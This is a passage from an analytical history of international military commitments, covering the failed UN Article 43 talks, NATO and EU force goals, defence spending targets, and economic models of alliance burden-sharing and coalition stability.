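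Under the agreed articles, the force would consist of national units drawn from each country's best-trained troops. The permanent members would initially supply most of it, though nobody would press a member to enlarge its army for the purpose. Units would remain under national command until the Council called on them. The Committee would then direct their strategy, while national officers continued to command each contingent. Those officers could communicate directly with their own governments on any matter. This was less than the right of appeal in the Beauvais agreement, but it gave governments a similar chance to object. The report did not cover who would pay for the force.

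In eleven of the sixteen disputed articles, the Soviet Union stood alone against the other four permanent members. The five divided differently on the rest. China and France, for example, wanted members to be able to take back their earmarked forces in a national emergency, which France thought should include floods and attempted coups. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union rejected this. The British warned that nobody could define an emergency precisely, so members might use one to evade their responsibilities. The Chinese and French proposal would have let each government decide when it needed its troops back, restoring much of the freedom that the 1921 resolutions had given League members.

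The most damaging dispute was over Article 11 of the report, which dealt with the permanent members' own contributions. The Soviet Union wanted each country to contribute the same number of land, sea and air forces. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in type as long as their overall size was similar.

Gromyko argued that the Charter gave the five powers equal responsibility for peace, so none of them should have a privileged position in the forces that enforced it. The Americans replied that equal contributions would limit every member to what the weakest could supply in each type of force. Neither China nor the Soviet Union had an aircraft carrier in service, so under strict equality the UN force would have had no carriers from any of the five. The Soviet proposal allowed the Council to make exceptions, but the Americans thought it would need so many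 that they would become the rule. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed any exception.

The American argument was stronger on military grounds, because five identical contingents would probably have made a poor army. But "comparable" was vague, since nobody had explained how many infantry divisions equaled a carrier. The United States was also far ahead in ships and long-range aircraft, so a Soviet government that already distrusted the West had some reason to worry about a UN force whose most mobile parts would be mainly American.

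The delegations also disagreed about where to base the forces. The Soviet Union wanted them to stay in their own countries. Britain, China and the United States wanted to let governments base them anywhere they had a legal right to station troops. France wanted an explicit list of permitted places. According to Levin, the Soviet Union feared that overseas bases would help its rivals surround it.

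### Rival estimates and deadlock

The Security Council discussed the report in June and July 1947. A UN survey of practice under the Charter, the United Nations' *Article 43*, sets out how the Council dealt with each article. It provisionally adopted all 25 agreed articles within two weeks, many of them on 20 June alone. It then turned to Article 11 and got stuck. To help with the discussion, it had asked the Military Staff Committee for a rough estimate of the total force it might need. A newspaper report, *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O*, gives most of the figures that the Committee submitted on 30 June:

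| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Aircraft | 3,800 | 1,200 | 1,275 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |

These numbers were for the whole UN force, not each country's share. China accepted the British estimate. A news round-up, The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, adds that the Americans also wanted 84 destroyers and 90 submarines. It puts a full-strength American division at about 14,000 men, which would make the ground force in the American estimate about 280,000 men. The Soviet delegation initially gave no figures because it wanted to settle the principles first.

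The Western estimates also differed widely. The Americans wanted about three times as many aircraft as the British or French, while the French wanted more ground troops than the British. These gaps might have been easier to close than the dispute over equality, since officers can bargain over a number of divisions. But a contribution that an American general found reasonable still had to satisfy other American officials. In September, Matthew Ridgway, the American army representative on the Committee, told the army's chief of staff that the secretary of state wanted reasons that would persuade his own UN delegation, and wanted to know what share of American forces the contribution would take (Ridgway, 1947, *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*).

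The Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947 and never reached the other disputed articles. All five delegations on the Military Staff Committee had submitted estimates by the end of that month, and a subcommittee spent the rest of the year trying to reconcile them. The Committee then studied the results for another six months. In *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*, its Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), told the Council that the Committee could make no further progress until the Council settled the disagreements over principles.

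The Security Council had asked the Military Staff Committee for help because its own members could not agree, and now the Committee was waiting for the Council. The same five governments controlled the outcome in both bodies, so passing the question between them could not resolve it. In 1961, the British minister Edward Heath told Parliament in a written answer that there had been no progress since 1948 and that he saw no sign that the prospects had improved (Hansard, 1961). No member has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

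### Volunteers in place of earmarked forces

The Security Council has no troops of its own, but it can authorise a group of willing governments to use force, because Article 48 of the Charter allows some members, rather than all, to carry out the Council's decisions. Levin counts three such enforcement operations, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya.

In June 1950 the Security Council backed the defence of South Korea while the Soviet representative was boycotting its meetings. That November the General Assembly tried to prepare for times when the Council could not act. It recommended that members keep units ready for UN service, but the units would remain national and each government could decide whether to send them. The Assembly also urged the Council to put Article 43 into effect as soon as possible, but the Council never considered this recommendation.

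Peacekeeping developed as a second substitute. Peacekeepers generally deploy with the consent of the parties to a conflict and do not use force offensively. The Assembly authorised the first armed peacekeeping force in 1956, after Israel attacked Egypt and Britain and France vetoed action in the Council, then joined the attack. In July 2024 there were eleven UN peacekeeping missions in Africa, Asia and Europe, all relying on troops that governments had volunteered.

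This system has allowed the United Nations to send many missions without resolving the dispute of 1947. A government can judge each operation on its merits, so it may be more willing to send troops than to sign a general promise. A coalition led by one country may also fight better than an army that needs five rival chiefs of staff to agree on its strategy. The United States took this view in the Gulf War of 1991, when it opposed putting the coalition's forces under the Military Staff Committee.

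The Security Council has to ask for troops each time, and governments can refuse, so it cannot warn an attacker that a force of known size is ready to move. The participating governments also keep command of the coalitions it authorises. Peacekeepers depend on the host country's consent. Egypt asked the UN force to leave in May 1967, and war with Israel broke out less than three weeks later.

Countries that supply troops have also lost some influence. Article 44 would have given them a vote on how the Council used their forces, but that right applies only to troops they provide under Article 43. In July 2024, none of the seven largest contributors to peacekeeping had a seat on the Council.

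The Military Staff Committee still exists but has no forces to command. It held 33 meetings in 2023 and mostly discusses peacekeeping missions. It can occasionally be useful. In 2012 it gave written advice on expanding support for the African Union's mission in Somalia, and the Security Council appears to have used some of it.

### Three rules and great-power rivalry

The right of each League member to judge for itself whether a state had broken the Covenant did relatively little harm in 1935, because nearly every government decided that Italy had. They disagreed about what to do next, and each could refuse a measure it thought too burdensome. This gave the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, great influence, because an oil embargo without French support would have exposed Britain to a war it might have to fight alone. A rule binding members to a common verdict would not have changed Laval's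 reasons for wanting to keep Italy as a friend.

Deferring contributions probably did more damage at the United Nations. In 1945 the five powers had just fought on the same side, but by the time they discussed numbers two years later, they were rivals. If the Charter had set even modest contributions for each member, the Council would have had something to call on while the arguments continued. But the drafters might not have been able to agree on those contributions in 1945 either, and some parliaments might have rejected a Charter that contained them, so the United Nations might not have been founded without the deferral.

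Even if every UN member had signed an Article 43 agreement to supply troops, the veto would have prevented the Security Council from using them against a permanent member, or against a country that a permanent member was determined to protect. The French delegation accepted this in 1947, noting that the plan assumed unanimity among the five permanent members. It hoped that the forces could at least stop smaller conflicts from spreading. Coalitions that the Council authorises face the same limit, so Article 43 would mainly have made the supply of troops faster and more certain, without greatly increasing the number of wars in which the Council could intervene.

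Great-power rivalry could have defeated the plan under any of these rules. The disputes in the Military Staff Committee support this explanation, because the Soviet Union was alone in most of them and its objections often reflected fear of Western advantage. But the Cold War seems not to have been the only obstacle, because when it ended several members tried to return to Article 43 and failed. In the early 1990s Russia supported putting the article into effect, and Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, suggested negotiating the agreements. The United States and Britain did not publicly support the idea, and the Council took no direct steps towards it.

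Levin notes another explanation, that governments were unwilling to give up control of their armed forces. The American position in the Gulf War fits this explanation well, but the 1990s are an imperfect test. Russia may have favoured Article 43 partly to restrain the United States, so some rivalry remained, and the Gulf coalition's success gave Washington little reason to want a permanent UN force.

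The veto does not explain why negotiations never began. Levin argues that the Council could open them through a procedural decision, which permanent members cannot veto. Such a decision would need nine votes from the present fifteen members. A permanent member could still decline to sign an agreement covering its own troops, but it could not stop other governments from negotiating theirs.

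## Defence pledges in NATO and the European Union

The United States, Britain and France never agreed on troops for the United Nations. But less than three years after the Military Staff Committee gave up in 1948, all three had assigned forces to a common commander in Europe through NATO, which twelve North American and European governments founded in April 1949. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so every government is about as free to judge as the League's members were after 1921.

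### A common command and a merged army

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Western governments feared that the Soviet Union might try something similar in Germany. That September the allies agreed to form an integrated force under one commander, and in December they asked for the American general Dwight Eisenhower to lead it. His headquarters opened in April 1951.

Eisenhower's powers resembled Foch's in 1918, except that governments assigned units to him in peacetime. He could plan how to use them, set standards for their training and inspect them. The governments still paid, equipped and disciplined their own troops, and each kept the right to decide whether to fight.

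The American government also wanted West German soldiers. France had been under German occupation only six years earlier, and its prime minister, René Pleven, responded with a plan for a European army in which Germans could serve without Germany having its own army. In May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community. Its members would have given up most of their national forces in Europe. National units of about 13,000 men would have served in mixed corps and worn a common uniform. The Community would have had a common budget and a nine-member executive.

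Four of the six parliaments ratified the treaty. Italy waited for France, where successive governments put off the vote because they doubted they would win it. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, warned that failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy. On 30 August 1954 the French Assembly nevertheless voted by 319 to 264 to end the debate without voting on the treaty. The Communists opposed rearming Germany against the Soviet Union, and the Gaullists did not want to lose the French army. Others objected to joining a merged army with Germany while Britain stayed outside.

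The governments agreed on a substitute within two months. West Germany would have its own army, join NATO and assign all its combat forces to NATO's commander. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the Continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of its partners in a smaller European treaty. Governments very rarely pool authority over specific troops in this way. When Britain wanted to save money in 1957, it asked its partners to approve a cut in these forces, and they agreed to one.

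The French Assembly narrowly approved the new arrangement in December, four months after rejecting the old one. The Soviet threat had hardly changed in that time, so the terms probably made the difference, including the British promise. But the new terms also required France to give up much less. A stricter arrangement can bind its members more tightly, but fewer governments may be willing to join it.

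NATO's looser design also let a dissatisfied member leave part of the alliance. In 1966 France announced its withdrawal from the integrated command, and the allied headquarters had to move to Belgium. France stayed in the alliance, and the other members ran the command without it until it rejoined in 2009. A member of the European Defence Community could not have done this easily, because it would have had no separate army to withdraw.

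### The Lisbon goals and the annual review

NATO's members had a commander by 1951 but far fewer troops than their military planners thought necessary. A committee led by an American, a Frenchman and a Briton examined each member's defence plans and finances to see how much more it could afford. At Lisbon in February 1952, the allies used the committee's work to set force goals of about 50 divisions and 4,000 aircraft by the end of that year, 75 divisions and 6,500 aircraft by the end of 1953, and 96 divisions and 9,000 aircraft by the end of 1954.

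The allies came fairly close to the first goal, about half of which consisted of reserves, but they abandoned the larger ones. In the early 1950s NATO had about 15 ready divisions in Central Europe and another ten in Italy and Scandinavia. Comparing those 25 with the goal of 96 exaggerates the shortfall, because many of the 96 were also reserve divisions that would have needed weeks to mobilise. Even so, the allies missed the goal by a wide margin.

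Rearmament was straining European budgets, and France was fighting in Indochina. West Germany could not raise the expected divisions while the French Assembly delayed. The threat also seemed less urgent after Stalin died in March 1953. The United States was coming to rely on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than divisions. In December 1954 the allies let their commanders plan on using nuclear weapons.

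The command survived because it was useful even with fewer than 96 divisions. A headquarters can plan for whatever forces it has, and each additional division helps. The League's oil embargo, by contrast, would have done little unless nearly every major supplier had joined. The American troops under the command also gave European governments a strong reason to stay.

The method used to prepare the Lisbon goals became NATO's annual review. Each government answered a detailed questionnaire about its forces, budget and plans. NATO's civilian and military staff compared the answers with what the commanders wanted, and then representatives of the other members questioned each government about the gaps. Finally, the members agreed on firm goals for the next year, provisional goals for the year after and planning goals for the third.

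Peer review of this kind helps with an assurance problem, in which members would contribute if they trusted the others to do the same. It also makes evasion more embarrassing. NATO's present planning process adds a rule called consensus minus one, under which a member cannot by itself block the list of capabilities the allies expect from it. The member can still fail to supply those capabilities, and the others have no formal penalty to impose.

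### A European force that never deploys

The members of the European Union returned to the idea of a European force in the late 1990s, after the wars in Yugoslavia had shown how much they relied on American forces. At Helsinki in December 1999 they adopted the Headline Goal, a pledge to be able, by 2003, to send 50,000 to 60,000 troops abroad within 60 days and keep them there for at least a year. Because troops abroad have to be relieved by others, this required a pool perhaps three times as large.

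In November 2000 governments offered more than 100,000 troops, about 400 aircraft and about 100 ships. This nearly filled the force on paper, but the units already existed, many were also promised to NATO, and each government could still decide whether to send its own. Governments offered much less of what they lacked at home, such as large transport aircraft. In 2003 ministers declared the force able to act but acknowledged that these shortages limited it. The next year they replaced the goal with a new one for 2010.

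The new plan relied on battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers each. From January 2007, two were supposed to be on standby at any time, for six months each, ready to deploy within about ten days of a decision. Governments named the units, trained them together and held them ready, which made them more firmly earmarked than the forces on the Headline Goal's lists, but the EU has never deployed a battlegroup.

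Sending a battlegroup requires a unanimous decision by EU governments and then whatever approval each contributing country needs at home. Germany, for instance, needs a vote in its parliament. The countries that happen to be on standby when a crisis comes also pay most of the cost, since a common fund covers only a small part, such as headquarters. Each of the governments with the most to lose from a deployment can therefore veto it.

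In late 2008 the United Nations asked the EU for troops for eastern Congo. Britain and Germany led the battlegroups on standby, and neither government wanted to send its soldiers. The EU did not send a force. Governments also considered and rejected using battlegroups in other African crises.

If EU members shared all the costs of deploying a battlegroup, the expense would no longer fall on whichever countries happened to be on standby, but that might not be enough to get the battlegroups used. A government would still be risking its soldiers' lives in a conflict that might matter little to its voters. EU members have sent troops to Chad and the Central African Republic through ordinary missions, for which governments volunteered once they knew the place and the task. In 2022 members agreed to build a larger rapid deployment force of up to 5,000 troops, partly from modified battlegroups,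 but they kept the requirement for unanimity.

### Buying weapons together

European governments also waste money by buying different tanks, ships and aircraft, which they have to maintain separately. In 2004 they created the European Defence Agency to help them cooperate on equipment. The agency's *Defence Data 2019-2020 Key findings and analysis* records that its ministers approved four collective benchmarks in November 2007. Two of these were for members to spend 20% of their defence budgets on equipment and research, and 35% of their equipment budgets on joint European projects.

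EU members have comfortably met their benchmark for spending on equipment and research. In 2025 they spent 32% of their defence budgets on these, the seventh year in a row above the benchmark, according to the Council of the EU. They have fallen far short on joint procurement. The joint European share of procurement was 11% in 2020 and 18% in 2021, according to EDR Magazine, which attributes part of the increase to more governments supplying data.

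The European Defence Agency's press release, *EU defence spending* (2026), puts collaborative procurement at 24% of equipment spending in 2025. That figure includes projects with countries outside the EU, so it is not comparable with the benchmark. The agency's full report, *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), puts European collaborative procurement at 11%, based on figures from only 19 of the 27 members. The agency suspects that governments under-report their joint projects. Member governments spent €115 billion on equipment in 2025, so the benchmark would require about €40 billion of joint European buying.

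The same ministers approved both benchmarks and attached no penalty to either. Buying more equipment mostly helps a country's own army and often its own factories, but buying it jointly requires governments to agree on a design, a timetable and which country's workers will build it. The river countries faced a similar problem in choosing a zero mark, but here the country that loses may have to close a factory.

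Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led European governments to spend more on defence, but it may at first have made joint buying harder. The European Defence Agency suggested in an earlier edition of its data that governments filling urgent gaps had bought ready-made equipment, often from outside Europe, because they found joint projects more complicated.

EU members also review one another's defence plans. Agence Europe's *Cooperation remains exception, says European Defence Agency* describes the results that ministers discussed in November 2022. The defence agency found that countries still planned "mainly in isolation" and were not convinced by European projects. Members classed 52% of their investments as national and 18% as collaborative, and gave no information about the remaining 30%.

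### Binding commitments in PESCO

In December 2017 twenty-five EU members launched Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for closer defence cooperation among those willing to accept further obligations. Denmark joined later, which left only Malta outside. Unlike the agency's benchmarks, PESCO's twenty commitments are legally binding. Each member submits an annual plan for meeting them. If a member stops meeting them, the others can suspend it by a qualified majority, without its vote, but they do not appear to have used this power.

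The commitments are easier to keep than their legal status suggests. The first requires members to increase their defence budgets regularly in real terms "in order to reach agreed objectives". According to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2021-2022*, a country "actively engaged in efforts" to reach 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) counts as being on a positive trajectory. The same report puts defence spending at 3.9% of GDP in Greece and 0.2% in Ireland. A rule this loose would be hard for a court or another government to enforce.

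PESCO also made binding the 35% benchmark for joint European procurement, which had been voluntary for ten years. The share was 11% in 2020 and, on incomplete data, 11% again in 2025, so the agency's data show no lasting effect from the change. PESCO's joint projects have also been slow. Most are still in the design or execution phase after more than five years, according to a finding by the European Parliament's research service reported in the Atlas Institute's *Industrial Attrition* (2026).

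Almost every EU member belongs to PESCO, so it has few of the advantages of a selective club. A smaller group might have set stricter terms and suspended members that did not meet them. But it would have left out many of the governments whose spending and equipment the EU most wanted to change.

Since 2025 the EU has also offered €150 billion in loans for defence purchases through its Security Action for Europe (SAFE) programme. A project normally needs at least two member states to qualify. The agency reports that some governments have begun opening existing contracts to others. This is promising, although adding a second buyer to a national contract is easier than designing a weapon together. The agency also notes that only a limited number of members have made full use of SAFE and the other measures in the same package.

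Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wants governments to give the European Defence Agency the means to "lead, not just facilitate", according to The Brussels Times' *Kallas calls for European Defence Agency leadership in EU defence* (2026). The article also quotes Jens Plötner, a senior German defence official, as saying that "hard core defence will remain intergovernmental".

### Two per cent, then five

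NATO's best-known pledge is for each member to spend 2% of GDP on defence. Its defence ministers agreed on the figure in 2006, and the allies' leaders adopted it at a summit in Wales in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea. The leaders worded the commitment cautiously, saying that members below 2% would "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade".

In 2023 NATO leaders made 2% of GDP the minimum for defence spending. At The Hague in June 2025 they set a target of 5% by 2035. NATO (2026) explains that at least 3.5% must go to core defence, mainly the armed forces and their equipment, and up to 1.5% can go to related needs such as protecting infrastructure and networks. Members submit annual plans showing a credible path to the 3.5%, and the allies will review progress in 2029.

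NATO revises its figures, so the number of members at 2% depends on which edition is used. The table compares the count in NATO's 2024 edition with counts from the tables in NATO (2025) and from the July 2026 figures. It excludes Iceland, which has no army.

| Year | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | July 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 3 | |
| 2015 | 5 | 4 | |
| 2016 | 5 | 4 | |
| 2017 | 4 | 3 | |
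| 2018 | 6 | 5 | |
| 2019 | 7 | 6 | |
| 2020 | 9 | 8 | |
| 2021 | 6 | 6 | |
| 2022 | 7 | 7 | |
| 2023 | 10 | 10 | |
| 2024 | 23 (estimate) | 18 (estimate) | |
| 2025 | | 30, with no figure for Germany (estimate) | 28 |
| 2026 | | | 30 (estimate) |

Many of the older differences come from small changes in GDP data that moved a country just above or below the target, but the recent ones matter more. In 2024 NATO expected 23 members to reach the target that year, but a year later its tables showed that only 18 had. In March 2026 its secretary general, Mark Rutte, wrote that all allies had reported meeting the target in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). By July the figures had been revised, and The Straits Times' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) lists three allies that had missed it: Czechia (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%).

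Spending figures for the current year are based partly on governments' budget plans, so the latest count tends to overstate how many members meet the target. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, says the July revisions replaced plans with official spending data. It expects only Slovenia to remain below 2% of GDP in 2026, but warns that Czechia could also fall short.

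Some members are already near or past the new target. Lithuania (5.33%), Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece should exceed 3.5% on core defence in 2026. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) lists 17 members as on course to meet the 1.5% guideline for related spending. But ICDS expects ten members to be only slightly above 2%, and Spain still objects to the 5% target.

### What moved the members

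NATO has published members' defence spending on a common definition since 1963, and its guideline of spending 2% of GDP dates from 2006. Publishing the figures was not enough to bring most members up to the guideline, which only three met by 2014 and seven by 2022.

The threat from Russia fits the record better, particularly its geography. These are the shares of GDP that six members spent, using NATO's 2025 tables for the first three columns and its July 2026 estimates for the last:

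| | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 3.09 | 5.33 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.16 | 3.36 | 4.92 |
| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 3.79 | 4.68 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| Italy | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 2.1 |
| Portugal | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.1 |

Lithuania and Belgium started out spending nearly the same share of GDP on defence. They had made the same pledge, went through the same reviews and appeared in the same published tables. By 2021 Lithuania had more than doubled its share, while Belgium's had barely moved. Lithuania borders Russia and its ally Belarus, while Belgium is more than a thousand kilometres from both.

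The timing also supports this explanation, although budgets respond slowly. Real spending by the European members and Canada grew by 3.8% in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion, then by 9.3% in 2023 and 18.6% in 2024. The last two figures are somewhat inflated because NATO added Finland to the total in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Without each year's new member, growth would have been about 7.6% in 2023 and 14.9% in 2024.

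American presidents have complained about European spending for decades, and Donald Trump has done so more forcefully than most. During his first term, from 2017 to 2020, spending by the other allies grew by about 4.6% a year, compared with 2.3% in the two years before. The acceleration was modest, and governments had settled most of the 2017 budgets before he took office. The 2024 rise also came before his second term, although he was campaigning that year and some governments may have been preparing for his return.

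Pressure explains the laggards' increases better than their own view of the danger does. Belgium, Spain and Luxembourg planned to raise defence spending to 2.00% of GDP in 2025, from 1.29%, 1.43% and 1.19% the year before. NATO's estimates for 2025 put nine members at either 2.00% or 2.01%. A government responding only to its own view of the danger would have little reason to stop exactly there, so these governments seem to have been trying to reach a number that the Americans would check. Albania and Czechia, two of the nine, later missed it.

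The published spending figures appear to have mattered, because they gave Washington a simple standard by which to accuse an ally of spending too little. The effects of American pressure and the Russian threat are hard to separate precisely, because the countries nearest Russia also rely most on American protection and so have the most reason to please Washington. Some of the increases in 2025 may also have been late responses to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

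Economists who study alliances have long expected smaller members to leave much of the cost to the largest. That was broadly true in 2014, when the United States spent 3.71% of its GDP on defence and the other allies together spent 1.40%. In 2026 the figures are expected to be 3.17% and 2.53%. The other allies may now be less confident of American protection, which would give them a reason to spend more even if no one pressed them.

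Common funding cannot explain much of the rise. NATO's common budgets are well under 1% of what its members spend on defence, and pay for things like headquarters and shared infrastructure. The SAFE loans came too late to account for the increases of 2023 and 2024. The European Defence Agency says the loans may have contributed to the rise it expects in 2026, but it cannot yet measure by how much.

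### Does spending measure coordination?

Critics object that a spending target measures how much members spend and shows little about whether their forces can fight together. NATO's definition of defence spending includes pensions for retired soldiers. A government can meet the target by spending heavily on these pensions, or on tanks that cannot use its neighbours' spare parts.

Defence spending as a share of GDP is also a problematic measure because it changes when the economy grows or shrinks. Lithuania spent slightly more in real terms in 2021 than in 2020, yet its share fell below 2% because its economy had grown faster. The combined share of the European members and Canada rose from 1.51% to 1.69% in 2020, but less than half of that rise came from higher spending, and the rest came from the pandemic shrinking their economies.

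The EU's figures strengthen the objection. Members' defence spending rose by 20% in 2025, but the European Defence Agency concluded that national approaches dominated. Euractiv's *EU defence agency warns rising budgets still undermined by fragmentation* (2025) quotes Nick Witney, the agency's first chief executive, who said that with so many overlapping procurement schemes "no one really knows who is in charge of the European rearmament effort".

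One argument for the spending target is that an army with no money cannot coordinate much. Another is that percentages are easy to compare, which avoids the kind of dispute that the Military Staff Committee had over "comparable" contributions. NATO also has a more direct measure, the capability targets that its planners give each member, and the 3.5% is meant to pay for them. But the detailed targets are secret, so voters and journalists can judge members only by the percentages.

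Cooperation can also fail while defence spending rises. France, Germany and Spain had planned to develop a fighter aircraft together through the Future Combat Air System project. ICDS lists the project's cancellation among the recent setbacks for European defence. All three governments were increasing their defence budgets at the time.

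## Theories of why members hold back

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that this pattern would appear if every government pursued only its own country's interest, whereas some observers thought that the smaller NATO members were less responsible.

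### Why large allies pay more

An alliance produces what economists call a public good. If it deters an attack, every member is safer, including any that paid nothing, and defending one more member often costs the others little. A government deciding whether to raise another division compares the cost with the benefit to its own country and ignores the benefit to its allies. It therefore stops adding divisions even though one more would be worth more to the alliance than it costs.

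Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect of size with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, whose people have the same incomes and tastes. Big Atlantis has twice as many people, so an extra unit of defence is worth twice as much to it but costs the same. Suppose Big Atlantis provides exactly twice as much defence as Little Atlantis and finds another unit only just worth its price. Little Atlantis then values that unit at half its price and cuts back, so Big Atlantis ends up paying more than two-thirds of the total. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis pays for everything, because it wants more defence for itself than Little Atlantis would have bought alone.

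Big Atlantis cannot easily pressure a small ally into contributing more. Cutting its own forces would hurt Big Atlantis most, and even a successful threat would gain it only the little extra defence a small ally can provide. By signing the treaty, it has also given up its best threat, which is to leave the ally undefended.

To test the model, the two economists ranked 14 NATO members by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 for 1964 and, with different data, 0.64 for 1960. With so few countries, a single exception can change the result considerably. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation would be about 0.73.

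They found a similar but weaker pattern at the United Nations, where larger members did better at paying their assessed contributions in 1961. Their results for foreign aid were mixed.

NATO's shared infrastructure provides a better test of the model. Each member paid the full cost of its own forces, but the members split the cost of common pipelines and supply depots by agreed percentages. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the allies' combined national income. It accounted for 74% of their military spending but only 37% of infrastructure costs. Smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income on infrastructure (correlation −0.54). This fits the model, because a member that pays 2% of each new pipeline saves very little by opposing one.

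But Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged other reasons for the reversal. The facilities were all in continental Europe, eventually became the property of the host countries and brought them foreign currency. Small members might have been willing to pay more for them under any rule.

The two economists also allowed for forces that serve national purposes, as Portugal's did. They reached the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may coordinate less but keep larger armies. Later economists developed the idea and found that the link between an ally's size and its burden weakened from the late 1960s, when NATO was coming to rely more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the territory where they are stationed. Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, pointed out that other assumptions of the model had attracted less attention.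 One is that allies decide on their contributions without consulting each other, although NATO members do consult in the annual review.

By 2026 the pattern of 1964 had partly reversed, with Lithuania expected to spend a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States. The model is consistent with this, since a country that borders an enemy may value defence more. But if such differences can explain almost any ranking, the ranking is weak evidence for the model, and the comparison with infrastructure is better evidence.

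Olson and Zeckhauser thought that American appeals to allies to pay a fair share would be ineffective and divisive. The allies whose defence spending stopped at almost exactly 2% of GDP in 2025 seem to be evidence against this view. However, those governments may have feared that American protection now depended on paying. If so, the United States had regained the threat of withholding protection, which the North Atlantic Treaty was supposed to have removed.

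### Ten members and a coalition of three

The dredging problem can be extended to more countries. Suppose ten identical countries can each make a contribution that costs 5 and gives 2 to every country, including the contributor. If *z* countries contribute, each contributor gains 2*z* − 5 and each of the others gains 2*z*. A country acting alone would pay 5 to receive 2, so nobody contributes. If all ten contributed, each would gain 15, for a total of 150.

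The numbers are invented, but the treaty negotiation follows the logic of Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whether to contribute, based on what is best for the group, and they always keep their word. Each outsider decides separately and never contributes, because contributing would leave it worse off by 3.

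| Countries that join | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | | 150 |

In a coalition of two, each member would lose 1 by contributing, so neither does. In a coalition of three, each member gains 1, and the coalition is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. If a fourth country joined, it would get 3 instead of the 6 it gets outside.

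No coalition of more than three countries is stable. A country that leaves a coalition of ten gets 18 instead of 15, because the other nine still do better by continuing to cooperate. Each of those nine then has the same reason to leave, and so on until three remain. The total gain is then 45, compared with 150 when all ten cooperate, and each outsider gains six times as much as each member. Every country would prefer to be one of the seven outsiders, and the model does not predict which three will be members.

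Countries that meet every year can punish one another for not contributing, but Barrett argues that a large group will not carry out the punishment. Suppose one of the ten countries skips a year, and the rule is that the other nine then stop for a year while the offender contributes to make amends. Each of the nine would receive 2 that year. If they forgave the offender and everyone contributed, each would receive 15. They would be strongly tempted to forgive, and the offender knows it. With only three countries, contributing together would bring each of them 1 and punishing would bring 2, so they would be willing to punish, and the limit is again three countries.

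A larger benefit from cooperation makes the stable coalition smaller. Here the cost stays at 5 and only the benefit changes:

| Benefit of one contribution to each country | Size of stable coalition | Total gain with the coalition | Total gain if all ten contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | 350 |

When the benefit of contributing is large, two countries gain by contributing even if no one else does, so the rest can rely on them. When it is small, almost every country has to take part before contributing is worthwhile. The countries gain more in total when the benefit is larger, but they achieve a much smaller share of the possible gain.

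The model leaves out differences in countries' size and in how much they can contribute, as well as the possibility that a country with a big enough stake may act alone, as Big Atlantis does. The model is more useful for explaining why wide participation is hard to sustain than for predicting how many countries will sign.

### Minimum participation rules

Suppose the treaty includes a minimum participation rule, under which obligations begin only when all ten countries have joined. A country that stays out then blocks the whole treaty and gets 0, while joining brings it 15, so all ten should join.

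Requiring all ten countries to join works only if nine would really refuse to go ahead without the tenth. Suppose one country announces that it will not join. The other nine can keep the rule and get nothing, or amend it and get 13 each. If they act in their own interest, they will amend it, so their threat to refuse is not credible. A holdout that expects this would stay out, because it would get 18 rather than the 15 it gets by joining. A minimum of three members would be credible, because two countries would lose by going ahead, but it would only produce the coalition that forms anyway.

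Governments may refuse for reasons that the payoffs leave out. They may worry that giving in once will encourage holdouts in the next negotiation, or their parliaments may not want to pay while a neighbour does not. The European Defence Community treaty needed all six ratifications, and the other five governments did not go ahead after France abandoned it in 1954. But a European army without France was probably worth much less to them, so they were giving up far less than 13 out of 15.

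*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports an experiment in which players voted on the minimum number of participants an agreement needed. The rule was highly effective when the best outcome required everyone to take part. When it required only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions, possibly because they thought it unfair to let the others free-ride. Players who act on this sort of resentment give up profit, but it could also make their threats to refuse more believable.

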